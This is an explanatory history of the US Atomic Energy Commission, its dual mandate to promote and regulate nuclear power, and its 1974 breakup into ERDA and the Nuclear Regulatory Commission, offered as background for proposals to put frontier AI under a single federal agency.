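# The Atomic Energy Commission, its 1974 breakup, and the case for a single frontier AI agency

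## What the Atomic Energy Commission controlled

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the United States agency in charge of military and civilian nuclear technology from January 1947 to January 1975. It produced the country's nuclear weapons, owned the laboratories that designed them, paid for reactor research, encouraged electricity companies to build nuclear power plants, and judged whether those plants were safe enough to run. Congress voted in 1974 to abolish it, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and nearly everything else to a second new agency. This history is relevant to current proposals to put all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, under a single federal agency.

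An agency's scope is the set of systems and hazards it covers, and its functions are what it does about them, which can include building, funding, promoting, licensing, inspecting and investigating. An agency that did nothing but inspect every reactor, weapons plant and hospital isotope in the country would have a very wide scope but a narrow function. The AEC had that wide scope and performed all six functions. The distinction matters because a legislature can shrink one without changing the other.

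Two books by historians on the NRC's staff describe in detail how the AEC worked. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) covers the years to 1962, and *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) continues to 1971. The NRC, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, paid for both books, though Mazuzan and Walker state that it did not restrict their access to documents or their conclusions.

### The monopoly of 1946

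President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Congress had argued mostly about the military's role. The first bill implied military control of atomic energy, and atomic scientists and others protested. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then led the drafting of a version that put civilians in charge of the agency and created a Military Liaison Committee to represent the armed forces. Government ownership was less contentious. Some of the most conservative politicians in Congress championed it, which Mazuzan and Walker find ironic because these men had spent their careers fighting big government.

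The government had a nearly total monopoly on atomic energy. It owned all fissionable material (the forms of uranium and plutonium whose atoms split and release energy), the plants that produced it, and the plants that made bomb components. No private company could own a reactor. Congress created a new class of secret, "restricted data", for information about atomic energy, required security investigations of everyone who worked for the Commission or its contractors, and allowed very little cooperation with other countries. The Act encouraged research on civilian uses, but weapons came first and reactors for electricity remained a low priority. Uranium was scarce, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and a few months later Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

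Five commissioners headed the agency. The president appointed them for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and they decided by majority vote because Congress thought a group would make such weighty decisions better than one person. The chairman had no more authority than the others. A draft of the 1954 Act called him the "principal officer". Commissioner Thomas Murray, who was already on bad terms with chairman Lewis Strauss, warned Congress that the phrase would open the way to a one-man commission, and the drafters changed it to "official spokesman". A general manager directed the staff and the daily work.

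Most of the people who worked for the AEC were employed by its contractors. In 1952, by Walker's figures, the AEC employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000; in 1969 the numbers were about 7,200 and 125,000. The AEC had inherited this arrangement from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and hiring so many scientists and engineers directly would have meant long delays. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, DuPont the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, and the University of California the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. *Time* magazine reported in January 1952 that the AEC controlled an area one and a half times the size of Delaware. General Electric and Westinghouse learned much of the reactor business on AEC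 contracts, and later sold most of the early commercial reactors, for which they needed the AEC's approval.

### The 1954 Act and the three duties

In 1950 David Lilienthal, who had just resigned as the AEC's first chairman, criticized the monopoly in *Collier's*, writing that no industry in the Soviet Union belonged more completely to the state than the atom did in America. Companies wanted to enter the industry. Monsanto proposed to build plants at its own expense that would make both electricity and plutonium, and other firms followed with studies of their own. The ban on private ownership of reactors led to an awkward arrangement at the power station that the AEC agreed to fund in 1953 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The AEC owned the reactor, while the Duquesne Light Company owned the turbine and generating equipment and paid the government for steam.

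Fear of the Soviet Union made civilian nuclear power urgent for Congress. Officials worried that other countries would move closer to the Soviets if they were first to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, and President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that he wanted to use the technology to benefit mankind. Demand for electricity would hardly have moved Congress on its own, since conventional fuels were plentiful and a presidential commission had projected the first serious shortages for around 1975.

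Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954. It let private companies own and operate reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the secret technical information. The government kept title to the fuel until Congress changed the rule in 1964, and it still operated all the uranium enrichment plants after that. Under the Act, the AEC had to keep making and testing weapons, encourage private industry to develop nuclear power, and protect the public from that industry's radiation hazards. The last two duties together formed a dual mandate, meaning that one agency was legally required both to promote a technology and to regulate its safety.

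To promote nuclear power, the AEC offered to do reactor research for companies in its own laboratories, to subsidise more research by the companies themselves, and to lend them fuel, waiving the usual charges for seven years. In 1957 Congress added the Price-Anderson Act, which provided $560 million of liability cover for a catastrophic accident, most of it from the government. Congress wrote much less about protecting the public. The 1954 Act repeatedly mentions the health and safety of the public, but Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion in the legislative record of what the dangers were. Congress left the AEC to set the standards.

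The conflict between the two duties was visible from the start, and members of Congress considered creating separate agencies. They decided against it partly because few people in the country understood reactors, and two agencies would have had to recruit from the same small pool. The technology was also so young that a research agency and a regulator might have worked at cross-purposes and held up the industry Congress wanted to create. These were decent arguments in 1954, but both depended on temporary conditions. People within the AEC worried mostly about too much regulation. Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues in 1955 that the great hazard was that this benefit to mankind would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

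It is hard to see how Congress could have made the agency broader than it was after 1954. Its scope ran from buying uranium to producing finished warheads, and included power stations, research reactors and the radioactive isotopes that doctors and farmers used. Walker lists ten roles that the AEC played in nuclear power alone, including subsidiser, publicist, supplier, inspector and arbiter.

### How a reactor licence worked

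In a power reactor, uranium atoms split inside metal rods, and the heat turns water to steam that drives a turbine. The splitting leaves behind intensely radioactive fission products, and the main danger to the public was that an accident would release them into the air or water. To build and run a plant, a company needed a licence from the AEC, which it could get only by persuading the agency that it had this danger under control.

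The AEC licensed nuclear plants in two stages. A company needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence, which it sought as the plant neared completion, to run it. Construction could therefore start before engineers had answered every technical question about operation, but the AEC might then have to judge a finished and very expensive plant.

A company seeking a construction permit usually began with informal talks about the site. It then filed an application, whose main part was a preliminary report on the plant's hazards. The AEC's licensing staff checked the site, design calculations, safety systems, plans for radioactive waste, and the containment building meant to hold in any release. They also checked whether the company had the money and skill to run a reactor. The staff did not expect complete design details at this point, only "reasonable assurance" that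 the company could build and operate the plant safely.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also examined the same application. It had up to fifteen members from outside the agency, mostly experts from universities and laboratories, and set its own agenda. In 1956 the committee was more cautious than the staff about an experimental reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, but the AEC issued the permit anyway and did not release the committee's report. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the committee to review every plant and publish its advice.

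A public hearing followed. At first a single examiner, a lawyer by training, ran each hearing and struggled with the engineering. From 1962 the AEC used three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards, each with two technical experts. The commissioners could review a board's decision, and an objector could appeal the commissioners' decision to a federal court. For the operating licence, the staff and the advisory committee did another review based on a final hazards report, but after 1962 a second hearing was optional. The AEC often granted a provisional licence first, which lasted up to eighteen months and capped the reactor's power.

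The hearings were less adversarial than they looked on paper. The staff and the company settled their differences beforehand, and no company went to a hearing if the staff opposed its permit, so both argued for the plant. Any opposition had to come from outsiders. Mazuzan and Walker report that, apart from the Michigan reactor, no member of the public contested an application between September 1957 and the summer of 1962.

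The AEC's dual mandate also affected how it licensed reactors. The 1954 Act created separate licences for commercial reactors and research facilities, and only the commercial licence required an antitrust review. Through the 1960s the AEC announced that nuclear power was now a commercial technology, yet it licensed each plant as a research facility on the ground that reactors had not yet proved their "practical value". This spared the utilities the antitrust review until Congress ended the practice in December 1970.

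### Two staffs under the same commissioners

The AEC's regulatory staff began as a very minor part of the agency. In 1955 the AEC put licensing into a Division of Civilian Application under Harold Price, a government lawyer who remained its chief regulator through the 1960s. The division both issued licences and helped companies that wanted to enter the business. The unit that evaluated reactor hazards had a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries when it joined the division, but it had fourteen professionals within a year. Price reported to the general manager, who also oversaw the people developing and promoting reactors.

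By 1961 that arrangement had become hard to defend. Two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, argued in a University of Michigan study that only separate agencies would solve the problem. President Kennedy said at a press conference that he thought there was already a fair balance. The AEC chose a smaller change. Commissioner Loren Olson proposed that a new Director of Regulation report directly to the commissioners rather than to the general manager, who already had thirteen officers under him and could not give safety his full attention. General Manager A. R. Luedecke objected that this would create red tape and duplicate support staff. The commissioners overruled him, partly because they feared that Congress might otherwise impose something worse, perhaps a separate agency. In March 1961 Price became the first Director of Regulation.

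As a result, the AEC gave promotion and regulation separate staffs under the same agency heads. The separation was partly real. In contested cases the regulatory staff could not talk privately to the commissioners about a pending licence, and in 1963 the staff moved to a building eighteen miles from headquarters. But the move was due to a shortage of space, and Walker reports that other offices found it convenient to have the regulators isolated, few in number and short of time. The regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, out of about 7,000 AEC employees, while utilities were ordering dozens of reactors far larger than any in operation. Chairman Glenn Seaborg estimated in 1967 that the Commission spent about a sixth of its time on regulation.

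Above all, the same five people still set policy for both promotion and regulation. "I work for the Commission and I work under their policy guidance," Price told Congress. Everyone in the government who regulated reactors therefore also had a stake in their success. This does not prove that promotion influenced any particular safety decision, which has to be judged from the records of individual disputes. AEC officials accepted in principle that there would eventually be a separate agency. In 1970, Seaborg and Price remarked that the AEC had been saying since 1955 that one might be appropriate "in five or ten years."

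### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress also concentrated control of atomic energy in one body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 1946 Act created. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either chamber could belong to one party. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and it was the only joint committee that could send legislation to the floor. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Because the subject was secret and highly technical, other members of Congress usually voted as the committee advised.

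Most federal agencies answer to several committees, so an agency in trouble with one can seek support from another or play the House against the Senate. The AEC could do neither with the Joint Committee, which by the early 1960s also authorised its entire budget, and it very rarely defied the committee. When the two agreed, though, the AEC had an ally that almost nobody in Congress would challenge.

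The AEC and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy agreed that the country needed more nuclear power soon, and the committee was, if anything, more impatient. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore sponsored a bill that would have made the AEC build six power plants of different designs, but the House narrowly defeated it. Holifield, who sat on the committee from 1946 to 1974, complained about licensing procedures that he thought slowed the nuclear industry and accused its critics of emotionalism. In 1962 the committee's staff director, James Ramey, became an AEC commissioner after heavy lobbying by Holifield, and he stayed for almost eleven years.

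This left people who thought the AEC too lenient without the usual recourse of a rival committee, with its own staff and a different outlook, that could summon the commissioners and ask hostile questions. They could still speak at licensing hearings or sue. From the mid-1960s critics made the Joint Committee's weak oversight one of their main complaints, and Walker observes that this pushed the committee and the agency closer together.

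The committee also helped preserve the AEC's five-member structure. In 1962 the Kennedy White House wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator, and the commissioners themselves wrote a letter recommending the change. Holifield disliked the idea, and it went no further. The political scientist Richard Neustadt, who advised on the question, explained that a five-member commission spoke "with a blurred voice and a relatively weak one", which suited the people who wanted to control it.

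### Where the authority stopped

The 1954 Act exempted the AEC's own weapons plants from the licensing required of private companies. The agency declared a policy of protecting workers and the public at its reactors, but it reserved the right to depart from its standards for national security reasons. The Director of Regulation could only advise on the safety of reactors the AEC owned, so the AEC alone judged the safety of its operations at Hanford and Savannah River.

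The AEC also read the law as giving it no authority over harms other than radiation, so it refused to regulate the waste heat that power plants put into rivers and lakes.

Protecting public health is traditionally a state responsibility, and in the mid-1950s many states wanted some part in regulating reactors. The AEC agreed to little more than consulting them. In 1956 Governor G. Mennen Williams of Michigan, who supported the Lagoona Beach reactor, asked for the advisory committee's report on it, and the AEC refused. Libby worried that states would start regulating "before they know an isotope from a cow", and Price wanted federal legislation to limit their role. Congress amended the Act in 1959 to define the states' role.

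The courts settled how much authority that left the states in a dispute over the Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota. The state's pollution agency gave the Northern States Power Company a permit that limited radioactive discharges to about two per cent of what the AEC allowed. The company sued, complaining that it could not run the plant economically on those terms, according to the Michigan Law Review note *Jurisdiction--Atomic Energy--Federal Pre-emption and State Regulation*. Both sides accepted the facts, and the only issue, according to the appeal opinion in *Northern States Power Company v. State of Minnesota*, was whether the AEC's authority over radioactive releases was exclusive.

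The District of Minnesota's *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1970) held that Congress had pre-empted the field through the 1954 Act and the 1959 amendment, leaving no room for state law. The Eighth Circuit upheld the decision in September 1971, finding that Congress had pre-empted state law by implication, though it had never said so outright. The court could have ruled more narrowly. The Environmental Law Reporter article *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that section 274(k) alone was enough to defeat Minnesota, because the state was plainly trying to protect people from radiation. The court also relied on section 274(c), which it read as giving the federal government sole authority over the construction and operation of nuclear plants, including limits on their discharges.

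Minnesota had wanted to be stricter than the AEC, and the ruling barred even that. The attorneys general of Maryland and Vermont joined the case as friends of the court. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision. In June 1972 the Illinois Appellate Court treated it as conclusive in *Common Wealth Edison Co. v. Pollution Control Board* and struck down Illinois's own law on radiation from nuclear power plants. States kept control over industrial zoning and water use, so they could still create difficulties for a plant on those grounds.

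## How the Commission was broken up

While the courts were confirming that only the AEC could limit radiation from power plants, the Nixon administration was trying to reorganise the government's energy programmes. Its first plan would have kept the AEC, but three years later Congress abolished the agency. The law was mainly intended to gather federal research on coal, solar, nuclear and other energy sources in one agency, so that the country could supply its own energy, and to end the AEC's dual mandate by giving safety regulation to people who had no part in developing or promoting reactors.

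### The plans of 1971 and 1973

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress to merge seven departments into four. One of the four would be a Department of Natural Resources, built out of the Interior Department, with a branch for energy and minerals. The idea came from an advisory council chaired by Roy Ash, a businessman who later ran the White House budget office. It responded to a complaint that too many agencies dealt with energy and none could set a policy for all of it.

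The Senate Committee on Government Operations, which handled these plans, set out their history in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report it published with its own bill in June 1974. Under the 1971 plan, the new department would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research and development, and the AEC would otherwise have carried on as before. The committee held hearings on the 1971 bill that summer but never sent it to the full Senate.

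By 1973 energy research had become central to the administration's plans. On 29 June Nixon proposed an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which would absorb the AEC's laboratories and production plants along with most of the government's major non-nuclear energy research. Its head would report directly to the president. The AEC's licensing and regulatory work would go to a five-member Nuclear Energy Commission. Nixon also proposed a Department of Energy and Natural Resources, much like the department he had proposed in 1971, and a five-year, $10 billion energy research programme.

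This was the first of the administration's plans to put promotion and regulation in different agencies. The Senate committee gave three reasons for the change since 1971: energy research had come to seem more important, the administration had decided to give it a central role, and the administration wanted to make the best use of the AEC's existing facilities. None of these concerned the conflict between the AEC's duties. On this account, the regulators got their own agency because the administration wanted the rest of the AEC for energy research.

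In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States, which made an existing energy shortage much worse. The natural resources department was the most contentious part of Nixon's package, and officials feared it would hold up the other two agencies. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider ERDA separately and pass the bill before the session ended. He presented ERDA as the way to make the country self-sufficient in energy.

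### Passage through Congress

Congress took another eleven months. Chet Holifield, who had defended the AEC for most of his career, sponsored the House bill. He chaired the House Committee on Government Operations and, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's list of its members, the Joint Committee's subcommittee on licensing and regulation. His sponsorship is not very surprising, because the administration's version would move the laboratories, weapons plants and reactor programme intact to a larger agency and keep the commissioners as regulators under a new name.

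The Senate committee held seven days of hearings between December 1973 and March 1974. Every administration witness supported taking up the bill on its own, including Dixy Lee Ray, the marine biologist who chaired the AEC. Most of the other witnesses also favoured the bill. The objections came from environmental groups and from citizens who had contested reactor licences. They expected ERDA to favour nuclear power over other sources because so many of its staff would come from the AEC, and they wanted the new regulator to have adequate powers. The committee called Ray and her colleagues back on 13 March to answer these objections, then amended the bill on both points. It approved the amended bill by ten votes to none on 29 May.

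Some of the pressure for changes came from within the AEC. On 13 May the agency's panel of outside reactor experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1974), wrote to Holifield proposing how ERDA and the new commission should divide their responsibilities. The first proposal concerned the licensing of ERDA's demonstration reactors, which it would build to show that new designs worked.

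The House and Senate at first disagreed on the regulator's name. The Senate committee wanted to call it the Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission. Holifield's report from the conference that reconciled the two versions, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1974), still had "Nuclear Energy Commission" in the bill's title. The final law uses "Nuclear Regulatory Commission".

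The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file of memoranda that staff prepared for President Ford, records the views of thirteen agencies on the final bill. None opposed it. The AEC recommended that Ford sign the bill, which would abolish the commission. He signed it on 11 October 1974, and ERDA and the NRC began work on 19 January 1975.

### Which purpose mattered more

The officials who drafted and handled the bill put energy research first. Ash, by then the budget director, told Ford that the bill's first major purpose was to consolidate research programmes. He listed the separation of nuclear promotion from safety second and called it "a reform long sought by many groups". The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) follows the same order in its opening declarations, and the Senate committee described separation as an "additional purpose".

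Drafters may have had many reasons for the order in which they listed things, so the sequence of events is better evidence. People had complained about the dual mandate for almost as long as it had existed. The law professor John Palfrey wrote in 1956 that Congress had "tried to have its cake and eat it, too". For nearly two decades this criticism led to changes inside the agency, such as the separate regulatory director of 1961, but did not break it up. A bill to divide the AEC reached Congress with the administration's support only after energy research became a presidential priority.

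In a brief account of its first fifty years, the NRC instead traces its founding to widespread criticism of the dual mandate as a conflict of interest. An earlier NRC history post (2014) quotes a congressman who described the AEC as "falling apart", and credits the United States with leading the way to credible oversight of the nuclear industry. The NRC has some reason to prefer a history in which it is the reform, but writers outside the government agreed with it at the time. In a law journal note, *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Gross (1976) took it as given that criticism had brought down the AEC. She described citizens who joined licensing cases because they believed that nobody inside the agency would ask the hard questions. They saw the hearings as a "stacked deck", and grew more suspicious because the AEC rarely refused a permit. The long public hearings on emergency core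 cooling in 1972 and 1973 had also damaged the agency's reputation.

*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) is the first detailed history of the Act's passage. Thomas Wellock is the NRC's historian and Eric Boyle the Department of Energy's, but they write that the views in the book are their own. In a DOE (2025) announcement of the book, Boyle attributes the Commission's abolition to "various factors" without singling one out.

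The energy crisis seems the better explanation of why Congress acted in 1974 and why ERDA was so large, but it does not explain why the regulators were put in a separate agency. The administration could have moved the whole AEC into ERDA, including its licensing staff, but years of complaints about the dual mandate would have made that very hard to defend. The critics had the most influence on the design of the new regulator, because the Senate committee rewrote that half of the administration's bill.

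### What went to ERDA

In section 2(c) of the Act, Congress found that it was in the public interest to separate the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions" from its other functions. It added that the separation should be orderly and leave both sides with enough technical and other resources.

Section 104 abolished the AEC. Congress gave ERDA's Administrator all the AEC's functions "except as otherwise provided in this Act", so the NRC received only what Congress specifically assigned to it. ERDA also got the division that developed nuclear weapons and the division that built reactors for the Navy. The head of the weapons division still had to be a serving general or admiral.

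A single Administrator headed ERDA, as the Kennedy White House had wanted for the AEC in 1962, and Congress kept the five-member commission only for the regulator. ERDA also took over the Interior Department's coal research office and its work on underground power lines, the National Science Foundation's development of solar heating and geothermal power, and the Environmental Protection Agency's research on alternative car engines.

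These additions were small beside what came from the AEC. The Senate committee published estimates, supplied by the budget office, of what ERDA would inherit for the 1975 fiscal year:

| Source | Budget ($ million) | Permanent staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| AEC: military development and production | 1,542 | |
| AEC: civilian energy, mostly nuclear | 1,453 | |
| AEC: physical, biomedical and environmental research | 554 | |
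| AEC: programme support | 230 | |
| AEC total | 3,779 | 5,988 |
| Interior Department | 372 | 1,106 |
| National Science Foundation | 37 | 13 |
| ERDA total | 4,188 | 7,107 |

By these figures the AEC supplied about 90 per cent of ERDA's money and 84 per cent of its staff. About 85,000 contractor employees also moved to ERDA with the AEC laboratories and weapons plants where they worked. The White House estimates of October 1974 were similar, with 7,124 employees for ERDA and about 1,900 for the NRC. Although ERDA was designed to explore every source of energy, it began as most of the AEC plus some coal and solar research.

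The Senate committee feared that nuclear staff and money would set ERDA's direction. It added a declaration that no technology should have unwarranted priority, and required that the Administrator and Deputy Administrator be able to manage research on every kind of energy. It also wanted each assistant administrator outside defence to receive at least 7 per cent of the civilian research money until Congress adopted a policy on non-nuclear research. The final Act kept the requirement for generalists at the top and created six assistant administrators, only one of them for nuclear energy and another for national security. The Act did not prevent ERDA from spending heavily on nuclear power. The administration's 1975 budget request gave nuclear fission $724 million, or 40 per cent of civilian energy research, and nearly two-thirds of that was for the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium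 than it uses.

### Why the Senate wanted more than a new name

The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and left its regulatory organisation unchanged. The sitting commissioners, who had spent years promoting nuclear power, would have moved to the new agency without another Senate vote, even though it was supposed to be independent of promotion.

The committee abolished the AEC and required the Senate to confirm every member of its successor, including any AEC commissioner the president chose to reappoint. It wanted the new commission to include members of both parties and expertise in reactor safety, health science and environmental science. It exempted sitting commissioners from these political and technical requirements until their current terms ended.

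Its other major change was to abolish the post of Director of Regulation, which Harold Price had once held. In 1972 the AEC had merged seven regulatory divisions into three directorates, for regulations, licensing and inspection. The Director supervised all three and so exercised nearly all the Commission's regulatory functions. The committee thought this made sense in the AEC, where the commissioners' development work outweighed regulation many times over and somebody else had to run the licensing staff from day to day. It thought commissioners who only regulated could supervise the work themselves, and that a powerful deputy would only separate them from the people who knew about particular problems.

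The committee replaced him with three directors of equal rank, one each for reactor safety, safeguards and safety research. Each would have direct access to the commissioners. The reactor job was in effect the old Director's post with a narrower range of duties and a higher place on the government pay scale.

Research had its own office because the AEC's safety regulators had depended on the development side of the agency for it. The 54 people who managed reactor safety research worked under the general manager, who also ran reactor development, and contractors did the experiments, mostly in laboratories that the AEC owned. Under the administration's bill, the new regulator would have continued to rely on ERDA staff or outside contractors. The committee thought that separation would be incomplete if the regulators had to judge a reactor using only research that its developers had managed,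 so it gave the NRC its own research managers and guaranteed them access to ERDA's laboratories. The regulators could now choose what to study, but they still depended on the developer for equipment because ERDA owned the laboratories.

The AEC's regulatory staff had also been small. In 1974 it made up 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 permanent employees and received about a seventh of the money the agency spent on civilian reactors. The committee expected the new commission to start with 1,923 people.

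### Safeguards inside the AEC

Safeguards are measures to stop people from stealing or diverting material that they could use to make a nuclear weapon. The AEC regulated safeguards as well as reactor safety, which is about preventing accidents. In 1974 the Senate committee reported that an internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands to be "entirely inadequate".

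The amounts in private hands were still small, but the government expected them to grow quickly. Most commercial reactors used uranium that was not enriched enough for a bomb, but they all produced plutonium as a by-product, which was suitable for weapons once a reprocessing plant had separated it from the spent fuel. The industry planned to begin using plutonium widely as reactor fuel in 1977. General Edward Giller, who ran the AEC's weapons programmes, told the committee that some time after 1980 the private sector would have more plutonium than the government, even counting what was in the government's weapons. The AEC conceded that skilled terrorists could use 44 pounds of plutonium to make a bomb that posed a credible threat. The committee also heard an estimate of half that amount.

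The committee also cited a forecast that American reactors would be producing 600,000 pounds of plutonium a year by 2000. The forecast relied on the AEC's expectation that the country would have about 1,000 large reactors by then, but it had close to a hundred. The internal study's finding did not depend on the forecast, because the study concerned the relatively small quantities that companies already held.

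One reason, according to the study, was that the AEC's regulatory division gave safeguards a lower priority than reactor safety. Safeguards staff were scattered across all three directorates, among people who dealt with accidents, environmental effects and antitrust questions, and no senior official was responsible for safeguards alone. The dual mandate does not explain this well, because reactor safety, which drew attention away from safeguards, was also the regulators' job. Moving the whole regulatory division to an independent agency, as the administration proposed, would have left the problem in place.

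The committee proposed a Bureau of Nuclear Materials Security, with a director equal in rank to the head of reactor safety. The bureau would bring together the scattered staff and study whether a federal security force should take over some or all of the guarding of private nuclear material. The committee considered reactor safety and materials security equally important to the public, and thought a serious failure in either could be catastrophic for the country and the industry.

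The final law gave safeguards a senior director, but one who was also responsible for other hazards. Ash's memorandum to Ford describes an Office of Nuclear Materials Safety and Safeguards that would license fuel plants and other non-reactor facilities, and regulate the processing, transport and handling of all nuclear materials.

### Two agencies instead of three

Congress moved only one of the AEC's three duties, regulation, to a separate agency. ERDA took over the other two, weapons and promotion, along with the laboratories that served both. The Senate committee expected the defence programmes to run "in much the same manner" as they had under the AEC. But it also asked ERDA's Administrator and the Secretary of Defense to spend a year studying whether to move the weapons work to the Defense Department.

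ERDA took over the AEC's weapons sites, such as Hanford and Savannah River, and like the AEC it both ran them and judged whether they were run safely. The Senate committee extended the NRC's licensing to ERDA's demonstration reactors and to long-term storage for highly radioactive waste, but exempted existing facilities.

Congress reduced the regulator's powers much more than the range of civilian hazards it covered. Unlike the AEC, the NRC could not build reactors, fund their development or encourage companies to buy them. It still regulated safety at power plants and fuel factories, the shipment of radioactive material and the protection of plutonium from theft. Congress could have given some of this work to agencies that already dealt with transport, pollution or crime, but it kept civilian nuclear hazards under one commission and divided the work among that commission's offices.

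ERDA lasted less than three years. On 1 October 1977 it and two other agencies merged into the new Department of Energy, which took over its weapons programmes and national laboratories. According to the department, over two-thirds of its recent budgets have gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, which includes maintaining the stockpile, research and cleaning up old sites.

Congress also abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its jurisdiction among several committees in each chamber, so someone who thought the NRC too lenient could now complain to more than one committee. The two-way division of 1974 lasted. Wellock and Boyle write that both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

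## Three readings of the breakup

People who have studied the AEC still disagree about whether Congress was right to break it up. Some think no agency can promote a technology and also judge its safety. Others think Congress dismantled an arrangement that worked, because an agency that wanted nuclear power to succeed had good reason to make it both safe and affordable. A third group, mostly academics and government auditors, thinks the organisation chart mattered less than how much money the regulators had, whether they controlled their own research, and whether outsiders could read the files and go to court.

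### One agency cannot do both

The Senate Committee on Government Operations argued in detail for separation in its 1974 report. It called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished" beside the part of the agency that developed reactors, and published budget figures to support the charge. The table below gives those figures, and its last column divides the regulatory budget by the number of nuclear plants.

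| Fiscal year | Civilian reactor development plus regulation ($ million) | Regulation only ($ million) | Regulation's share | Plants | Regulation per plant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1969 | 239 | 9 | 3.8% | 104 | $87,000 |
| 1970 | 229 | 12 | 5.2% | 114 | $105,000 |
| 1971 | 232 | 16 | 6.9% | 140 | $114,000 |
| 1972 | 287 | 27 | 9.4% | 177 | $153,000 |
| 1973 | 335 | 45 | 13.4% | 194 | $232,000 |
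| 1974 | 386 | 54 | 14.0% | 247 | $219,000 |
| 1975 (proposed) | 506 | 68 | 13.4% | 297 | $229,000 |

The plant count includes plants that were running, under construction, under review, on order or only announced. The 1971 count comes from dividing the committee's estimate of $70 billion invested by the $500 million per plant it assumed for those years.

In 1969 the AEC budgeted about $26 for developing civilian reactors for every dollar it budgeted for regulating them. That ratio was lopsided for an agency licensing dozens of very large plants, and it supports the charge of neglect. But some imbalance was inevitable, because building experimental reactors costs far more than reviewing designs.

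By the same figures, regulation grew faster than the industry. Between 1969 and 1974 the regulatory budget grew sixfold while the number of plants grew about 2.4 times, so the budget per plant rose from about $87,000 to about $219,000. These are current dollars, so inflation accounts for part of the rise. The development budget grew by only 44 per cent. Most of the growth in the regulatory budget came before anyone in the administration had proposed a separate regulator. Nixon did so on 29 June 1973, the day before the end of a fiscal year in which the regulatory budget was already five times its 1969 level. After that, regulatory spending per plant levelled off.

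The $54 million for 1974 leaves out research on reactor safety, which the development side managed. The committee expected the new commission to have a 1975 operating budget of $125.4 million, almost twice the $68 million proposed for regulation under the AEC. But $53 million of that was for research, and the remaining $72 million or so was only slightly more than the AEC figure. The committee estimated that the whole reorganisation would add only about $4 million a year to federal spending. Most of the apparent increase was therefore existing research money that the regulators would now control.

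Budgets cannot show whether the AEC's wish to promote reactors changed its judgment about them. The NRC's short history of its origins gives an example from the dispute over the Lagoona Beach reactor, which a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison planned to build within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. In June 1956, while the AEC was still considering the application, Representative Clarence Cannon told AEC chairman Lewis Strauss that the utilities did not really intend to build anything. Strauss, who wanted to show that industry was making progress, answered that they had already spent eight million dollars and would break ground on 8 August, and that he planned to attend the ceremony.

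Strauss was doing part of his job by defending the reactor programme before Congress, but he spoke as though his agency had already granted the permit. This can happen without corruption, because a person who must report progress to Congress will find it awkward to announce that the showcase project has failed a safety review.

The NRC's history concludes that the AEC's three functions "proved to be incompatible" within one agency, and that putting weapons and promotion first gradually damaged the AEC's credibility on safety. This is mainly a claim about trust. An agency can lose the public's confidence even when its decisions are sound, so a reader could accept the NRC's conclusion and still doubt that the AEC ever licensed an unsafe plant.

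Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists was among the critics who pressed the Senate committee for a stronger regulator. The advocacy group had challenged the AEC on reactor safety. Ford testified in December 1973, on the same day as witnesses from Friends of the Earth and Environmental Action.

Research on other agencies gives the argument some general support. Carrigan and Poole (2015) review studies of how governments structure regulators and describe a problem called priority goal ambiguity, which arises when staff have several goals and too much room to decide which comes first. Staff spend time working out what their superiors want, and colleagues handle similar cases differently. The problem can be especially acute when one goal is to restrain an industry and another is to help it.

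The political scientist Christopher Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested this with ratings that the George W. Bush administration gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. A Cato Institute review of the book reports that he matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies. On average, regulators that also had other duties scored 32 per cent below those that only regulated, and 17 per cent below agencies that did not regulate at all. One obvious weakness, which Carrigan concedes, is that the executive branch was rating its own programmes. Agencies with mixed duties may also have had harder jobs, so we cannot infer from the gap how much an agency would improve if Congress split it.

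### One agency should do both

Jack Devanney, an engineer who has worked on new reactor designs, thinks Congress was right in 1954 and wrong in 1974. He starts from the claim that regulating any useful but dangerous activity means balancing safety against cost. If the regulator gives safety too little weight, people get hurt and the public may reject the technology. If it gives safety too much, companies spend money that would have done more good elsewhere, and in the worst case the technology becomes too expensive to build.

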